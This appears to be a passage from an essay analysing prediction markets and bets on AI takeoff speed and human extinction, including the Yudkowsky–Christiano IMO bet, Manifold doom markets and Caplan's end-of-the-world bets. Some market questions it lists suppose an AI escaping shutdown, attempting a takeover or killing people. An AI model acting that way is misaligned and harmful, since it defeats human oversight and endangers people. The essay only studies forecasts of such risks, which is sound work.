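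This rule is much easier to apply, but it measures how quickly opinion changes. When the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed, and the author's trend line pointed to a majority by February 2025. As late as April 2025, traders in RemNi's series gave AGI only a 5% chance of arriving before 2026, so the poll's respondents were evidently using a lower standard. A low standard for AGI makes the measured period start earlier, so a NO is more likely however fast the technology is moving. The proofs of 2026 could count here without expert agreement, but only if they persuaded enough voters. If they persuaded people about AGI and superintelligence at around the same time, the market would record a fast takeoff.

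Manifold's *5-Year Super-Exponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* is a market on whether AI capabilities will grow faster than exponentially for at least five years in a row before 2040, with AI itself doing most of the work. Exponential growth means doubling at regular intervals, so here the intervals must keep getting shorter, and a curve fitted to the early years must underestimate the later ones. The question does not involve AGI, so AI's mathematical results could help establish such a trend even if nobody called the systems AGI.

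However, the five-year requirement excludes the fastest takeoffs. If the first doubling takes time *d* and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it, infinitely many doublings fit into *d*/(1 − *r*). If the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, that is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five years. Real growth would hit some limit before then. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few months, the market would probably resolve NO, since the rules also exclude a single freak jump. The price was 48%, but only one person had traded, for a total of Ṁ5, so it is almost no evidence of what Manifold's users believe.

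### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

A bet that came from an argument about takeoff has at least produced a result. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano expected the economy to speed up visibly first, in line with his definition of a slow takeoff, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. They looked for something to bet on and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which the world's best high-school students try to solve six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours.

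In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more, which they later treated as exactly 16%. Austin Chen, Manifold's co-founder, then set up a market on the bet.

| Date | Market on the bet | Market with stricter rules |
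|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | – |
| Autumn 2024 | about 70% | – |
| January 2025 | 85% | – |
| Spring 2025 | 82% | 77% |
| Later, before the July 2025 contest | 45% | 52% |
| After OpenAI's announcement, July 2025 | 93% | – |

The price rose in 2024 after Google DeepMind reported a silver-medal score, and again in January 2025 after OpenAI's o3. It then fell by almost half in the months before the contest. Traders had posted a study in which leading language models scored under 5% on the American competition that helps select the country's IMO team. Uncertainty over the rules may have contributed, but it can't explain the whole fall. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* had clear rules from the start, and its price still fell by about a third, from 77% to 52%.

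The rules of the market on the bet were less clear. Christiano had written about an AI built before the Olympiad, whereas Yudkowsky had written about the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025. By then, AI companies could have trained their models on the Olympiad's questions and answers. The market would also resolve YES if either man acknowledged a success, which one trader thought biased it towards YES. Others disagreed about whether a new model could win the bet by solving the problems from 2024.

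In January 2025 Christiano told traders on Manifold that he would judge only the 2025 contest. He later posted detailed rules, which appear in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to work within the students' time limits, and its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems or make a hundred attempts and report the best. He added that if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on a later attempt at the same problems, the two hadn't been predicting the same event.

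OpenAI and Google DeepMind made that dispute moot in July. Each company's language model solved the first five problems within the time limits and scored 35 out of 42, the cut-off for gold. Christiano confirmed the result and the market resolved YES.

Several stored copies of the page instead show the market as resolved N/A on 9 December, because they are copies of the sweepstakes version. Manifold's staff had opened that version hastily, and explained on Manifold that they closed it because the criteria weren't good enough for prizes. The mana version, which shared its comments, continued until July 2025.

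### Did real-money traders disagree?

Before the contest, a trader pointed out that the chance of gold was about 30% on real-money markets and 70% on Manifold. Another trader replied that the real-money markets were probably about open-source AI. If so, the gap would not show that Manifold's users are too optimistic about AI.

The rules support that reply. Kalshi's market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, where a YES share cost 30 cents, relied on the IMO Grand Challenge and XTX Markets to verify the result. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the first day of the Olympiad, a condition Yudkowsky had called foolish in 2021. XTX Markets, a trading firm, funds a separate prize for open AI models. Neither winning company had released its model.

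Polymarket used the same challenge and prize to settle its question. About $1 million was traded there, and Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of the trades, shows YES ending at 0.1 cents. Those traders were practically certain of NO in a year when Manifold's market resolved YES. A 30% chance for Polymarket's real-money question and a 70% chance for Manifold's could both have been reasonable.

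### What the result says about takeoff

Christiano scored the bet in bits. If two people give an event different probabilities and it happens, the one who gave it the higher probability gains the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Yudkowsky therefore gained log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should in theory now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit.

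This was a weak test from the start. Even if 16% was exactly right, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about a twentieth of a bit. Christiano also agreed with a commenter that doubling anyone's weight would be too much, since neither man had thought about the question for more than a few hours.

By the same rule, Manifold's 40% in early 2022 scored about 1.3 bits more than Yudkowsky's 16%. The crowd probably doesn't deserve credit for all of that difference, because the trader who had just pushed the price down from 58% thought NO was still underpriced but expected the bet to tie up mana for years.

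Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. The first change multiplies the odds by 2 and the second by about 2.3, so by his figures the medal was at least as informative about takeoff speed as about timelines.

His reasons make the takeoff figure less convincing. He thought a gold medal would show that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on than on steady improvement as models grew. But he warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. It also didn't test his expectation of heavy investment in economically important areas before a takeoff. Both issues are central to his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

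By 2025 the field had become crowded. DeepMind had scored 28 points the year before, with a more specialized system and more time, so gold took only one more problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that even this step revealed little, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had been most confident about the sixth, so Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, noted that the bet's outcome wasn't entirely clear-cut.

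Some evidence points to a more sudden change. OpenAI said it had used new general-purpose methods and that the result surprised many of its researchers. Christiano told Manifold's traders that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. Both statements suggest that AI improved faster than expected, but fast progress towards human level is compatible with either a short or a long AGI–ASI gap.

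The medal is better evidence about timelines. Mowshowitz reproduces a median forecast for the first AI gold that moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. A commenter on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post about a separate bet, estimated that the hardest research problems take people 100 to 1,000 times as long as Olympiad problems, with transformative research and development somewhere in between. On that view, a gold medal means AI has less progress left to make. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt thought it obvious that the medals didn't put an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly on the horizon, and such a proof arrived sixteen months later.

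Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find a better bet. Yudkowsky listed several events he thought were more likely in Christiano's view of the future than in his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but they had trouble deciding when Yudkowsky would win. He would be right if the world ended too soon for four years of growth, but his winnings would then be worthless.

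Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky earlier, for example if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted this was arbitrary and the payment would still come just before the end of the world. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but Christiano reported that they found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days".

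## Why extinction markets behave like opinion polls

Manifold's main extinction market, by James Dillard, is about whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. In June 2026 Accrue, a website that tracks prediction markets, listed it at 14%, with 814 traders and a volume of 4.2 million mana (which Accrue shows with a dollar sign). A market on the same question with a 2030 deadline was at 4% in January 2025, according to Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025*.

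Another market covers human extinction from any cause before 2030, and resolves NO if even one human is alive on 1 January 2030. Its price should be at least as high as the price for extinction by AI, which is only one possible cause. The market's creator, a user called jack, wrote on Manifold that its price was lower and that this didn't surprise him. He blamed the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than a general event that includes it. He also thought the incentives that normally make prediction markets accurate work against accuracy when the subject is extinction.

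### The argument that prices are too low

A YES share in an extinction market pays Ṁ1 only if everyone is dead, when no one can spend it. A trader who wants only mana has no reason to hold YES until the market resolves, even if she is 90% sure that AI will kill everyone. She should hold NO, because NO wins in every future where she can spend her winnings. If everyone traded this way, the price would be close to zero whatever they believed.

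The first premise has an exception. jack's market defines humans as biological, so if everyone uploaded their minds to computers and Manifold were still running, the market would resolve YES and the uploaded traders could collect their winnings. The second premise is hard to dispute, although one user has opened a market on whether an AI that wipes out humanity will resolve the relevant markets correctly.

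The more serious objection is that traders don't have to hold their shares until the market resolves. In Manifold's *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur*, one trader asked what use an extinction option was to human traders. Another replied that you could buy it, wait for others to push the price up to 10%, and sell. Someone who spent Ṁ100 on YES at 4% and sold at 10% would have Ṁ250, ignoring the effect of her own trades on the price.

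A trader who plans to resell doom shares needs someone to buy them. Just before the deadline, a trader who wants only mana has no reason to buy. A trader who foresees this won't buy the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to today. Resale can support the price only if some people buy for other reasons, or if traders expect others to make mistakes. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) compares such markets to "stonks", Manifold's name for markets that never resolve, where the only reliable way to profit is to guess how other people will trade. A trader who buys doom shares to resell them is forecasting how worried Manifold's users will be next year.

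Some people evidently buy for other reasons, since the price is 14% rather than zero. Mana is play money, so traders lose little by using it to state an honest opinion. Others may accept a loss to draw attention to a danger they take seriously, and a few of the site's richest users could hold the price wherever they wanted.

Doom prices only loosely resemble the results of expert surveys, though their defenders also cite the similarity in their favor. The median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey put the chance of human extinction at about 5%, according to Manifold's *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI*. jack cited a Metaculus forecast of 1.4% for extinction from any cause by 2100, and a range of 1% to 6% from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in which experts and experienced forecasters debated such risks. Manifold's 14% is higher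 than all of these. Closer agreement wouldn't prove much, because traders have read the surveys.

If traders bet sincerely, the price records their opinions, but the usual reason for preferring a market to a survey doesn't apply. A market is supposed to be better because people who are wrong lose mana to people who are right, which gives accurate traders more influence. In a doom market, nobody gains anything by being right about extinction. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such markets, called many of them "mana-weighted polls". Survey researchers at least choose their respondents and count each of them once, whereas a mana-weighted poll gives the most weight to people who have done well in markets on elections and sport and care enough to bet.

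### Why few traders correct a high price

In June 2026, a NO share in the 2100 market cost Ṁ0.86. If humanity survives, it pays Ṁ1 about 73.5 years later. That is a total return of 16%, or 0.2% a year.

A trader who thinks the price is far too high still has little reason to bet against it. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction at 2% and wants a return of at least 1% a year for tying up her mana. At that rate, Ṁ1 in January 2100 is worth about Ṁ0.48 to her today, so a NO share is worth 0.98 × 0.48, or about Ṁ0.47. She will buy NO to hold until 2100 only if the market is above 53%. Loans reduce the drawback of tying up mana, but she would also have to wait much longer than Manifold has existed, and probably longer than she will live.

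The same effect keeps the prices of sure things below 100%. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* attributes it to both sides having to pay for their shares in advance. The side betting on the likelier outcome also has to pay more. At 14%, every Ṁ1 bet on YES needs about Ṁ6 bet on NO, and at 2% it needs about Ṁ50.

Hardly anyone seems to have been correcting the prices for different deadlines. In early 2025, Manifold's markets on AI extinction before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. Read literally, those prices mean that if AI hasn't killed everyone by 2060, it almost certainly won't by 2150. More likely, traders had one number in mind for "AI kills everyone" and no reason to work out how it should change over ninety years.

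Traders have more reason to correct a price when the deadline is shorter. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* mentions a Manifold price of 30%, from around autumn 2023, for AI extinction before 2030. A NO share bought then would have returned almost 6% a year. By January 2025 the price listed for that question was 4%, so a NO share would return only about 0.8% a year and traders had little profit left to make by pushing the price lower.

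Traders are discouraged from buying YES because they can't collect if humanity goes extinct, and from buying NO because the payout is so far off. The price is therefore set mostly by people who trade to express their beliefs or to resell their shares. In the 2100 market, it could be well above or well below the probability those people would give if they had a reason to be accurate. The direction of the error is easier to predict in the 2030 market. As the deadline approaches, buying NO becomes a quick, nearly riskless way to earn mana, while buying YES remains pointless, so in the last months the price is more likely to be too low than too high.

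### Markets that survivors can collect on

Manifold's users have tried several ways around the payout problem. Most of them replace extinction with something that leaves people alive to collect.

| What the market asks | Date of price | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 5% of humans within three months, before 2030 | Before April 2025 | 5% | 7 |
| A botched AI takeover or escape from shutdown kills over 100 people before 2050 | June 2026 | 27% | 54 |
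| A rogue AI causes a million deaths before 2100 | February 2026 | 78% | 8 |
| The next survey of AI experts gives extremely bad outcomes a median above 5% | May 2026 | 69% | 49 |
| The right estimate of AI risk in 2023, as judged in 2100 | September 2025 | 38% | 17 |

Markets on smaller disasters can pay out normally. They could also help to measure extinction risk if each larger size of disaster were less likely than the last by a steady factor, as is roughly true of epidemics. Yudkowsky rejected that assumption in a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. He thought an AI able to kill that many people would usually kill everyone, and that killing half a billion while leaving Manifold able to pay out was a narrow and unlikely case. Someone asked him what would make AI go suddenly from killing no one to killing everyone, which is partly a question about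 takeoff speed.

The prices seem to support him. Extinction by AI before 2030 was at 4%, and the death of over 5% of humans was at 5%, a price that came from seven people. Taken literally, these prices imply that four in five such disasters would kill everyone. But someone who wants mana can collect on the second market only if there are survivors, so the 5% might be an estimate of the survivable disasters alone.

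The other disaster markets are just as hard to combine. The eight traders in Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* put 36% on dates up to 2050, while Accrue listed 27% for a botched takeover killing only a hundred people by the same year. The two prices don't strictly contradict each other, since a rogue AI could kill people without attempting a takeover, but few readers would guess from the questions that the deadlier event had the higher price.

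Yudkowsky tried a different method in his own market on AI extinction before 2030. It is due to resolve N/A at the start of 2027, so neither side gains by waiting for the outcome. Until then, a trader's displayed wealth rises or falls with the price, so traders are betting on one another's opinions. In early 2025 his market stood at 13%, while an ordinary market on the same question was at about 5%. Removing the advantage of NO may have raised the price, but the market may also have attracted people who agree with Yudkowsky.

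Other markets are directly about opinions. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* pays out when the next large survey of AI experts appears, so its traders have a good reason to predict the survey accurately but no reason to check whether the experts are right. Kendiukhov's list includes markets on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% or 90% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Yudkowsky has written that he avoids turning his intuitions about AGI dates into probabilities, so both could resolve NO even if he became almost certain. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is about whether he will then admit he was wrong, which depends on his character as well as on AI.

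### Asking the survivors, or asking how

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* is meant to resolve through a poll that year of experts, including any superintelligences, on what probability people in 2023 should have given to extinction or a worse fate by 2075. Everyone polled will have survived, and a commenter on Manifold expected enormous hindsight bias. Another commenter, Camille Perrin, said that if AGI always leads to extinction, anyone alive to answer will live in a world that never built it. A third replied that people have estimated how risky the Cuban Missile Crisis was without such a large bias. Even if the experts polled can do the same for AI, traders in this market are forecasting those experts' opinions more than seventy years ahead.

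Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* includes an international moratorium, a long slump in AI progress and a benign superintelligence among its answers, and resolves N/A if everyone is dead. This is a sound design for a conditional question because traders can ignore the futures in which everyone dies. It also means that the market's prices can't measure how likely survival is.

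Kendiukhov's own "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" has the opposite condition, so no answer in it can ever pay a living person. When he wrote about it, the leading answer was a gradual takeover of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. That answer doesn't imply a slow takeoff, because an AI could become superintelligent in a week and then spend decades taking over resources. Manifold's "If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible" shows how loosely people trade on such questions. In May 2026, after nine people had traded, it had Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48%, and its thirteen answers added up to 365%, although its main rule assigns responsibility to the organization that built the decisive system.

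### Paying the pessimist first

In 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan agreed on a bet that avoids the payout problem. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, he gets to use the money and never repays it. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

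Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a return of 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that. The chance of doom at which the bet is fair depends on how much less Yudkowsky values money in 2030 than money in 2017. If he discounts later money at a real rate of *r* a year, the bet is better for him than doing nothing if he thinks the chance of doom is above 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2. That threshold is 50% at a rate of zero, 35% at 2%, and zero at 5.5%. But an ordinary loan would also go unrepaid if the world ended. If he could have borrowed $100 at a real rate of 2%, he would have owed about $129 in 2030, so the loan would have been better than the bet whatever chance he gave to doom. His accepting the bet is therefore little evidence of what he believes. The motive he gave in the terms was to try to exploit Caplan's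 perfect betting record to save the world.

Caplan made a second bet with Greg Colbourn, announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn will owe $500 plus inflation in 2030. With about three and a half years to run, the bet is a loan to Colbourn at around 22% a year. He gains only if he puts the chance of doom above 46% when discounting later money at 2% a year, or above about 5% when discounting it at 20%. An ordinary loan at a lower rate would have suited him better, whatever he believed. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027* gives stronger evidence of his views. It describes a larger bet of the same kind and quotes him as expecting AGI within five years and a 90% chance of doom if it arrives. The other bettor put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million.

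Caplan also argued that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he had never met one who did. Their failure to borrow is weak evidence of insincerity. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 20% still sees an 80% chance of having to repay the debt. Someone more certain may want to spend the remaining time trying to prevent the disaster, and a personal loan would do little to help with that.

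### What a doom price could show about takeoff

A takeoff at either speed could end in extinction or go well, so even an accurate market probability of extinction would be poor evidence of speed. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, which would kill everyone half the time, and an 80% chance of a slow one, which would do so 5% of the time. The total risk is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. The total is also 14% if a fast takeoff has an 80% chance and would kill everyone 15% of the time, and a slow one has a 20% chance and would do so 10% of the time.

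Takeoff speed matters more when a market's deadline is near, because a slow takeoff may not have time to end in extinction. jack gave an example on Manifold when he argued that a 14% forecast for this decade was at least not absurd. He multiplied five Metaculus forecasts: a 50% chance of weak AGI by the start of 2027, a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of it, a 50% chance that the transition goes badly, a 75% chance that a large AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people, and a 40% chance that the rest then die out. The product is 3.6%, but he thought the true figure was much higher because the events are correlated. The second forecast directly measures the AGI–ASI gap, and doubling it would double the product. Doubling the chance of early AGI would have the same effect, so nobody can infer the gap from the market price.

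Counting from AGI instead of from a calendar date removes one of these unknowns. The Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, stood at 2% in October 2025 with 142 forecasters, who gave opinions and did not bet. A low figure could still mean they expected a slow takeoff, or a fast one that people survive.

A market on a fast takeoff that kills everyone would separate these cases, but its YES shares would be as useless as those in any other extinction market. The problem also affects markets that don't mention extinction, such as the one on a fast takeoff within six months of AGI. Suppose a trader puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 20%, thinks half of fast takeoffs would kill everyone, and expects no extinction otherwise. She then has a 90% chance of being alive to spend her winnings, including a 10% chance of surviving a fast takeoff. If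 she wants only mana, she should pay no more than 10/90, or about 11%, for a YES share, even though she considers a fast takeoff 20% likely.

Isaac King, a Manifold user, noticed the same effect in the market on when most AI researchers will agree that superintelligence exists. He argued that a trader who expects superintelligence to kill everyone should buy "after 2040", since superintelligence arrives late in most of the futures where people learn to control it in time. A trader who follows his advice shifts the market toward later dates because she thinks superintelligence is dangerous.
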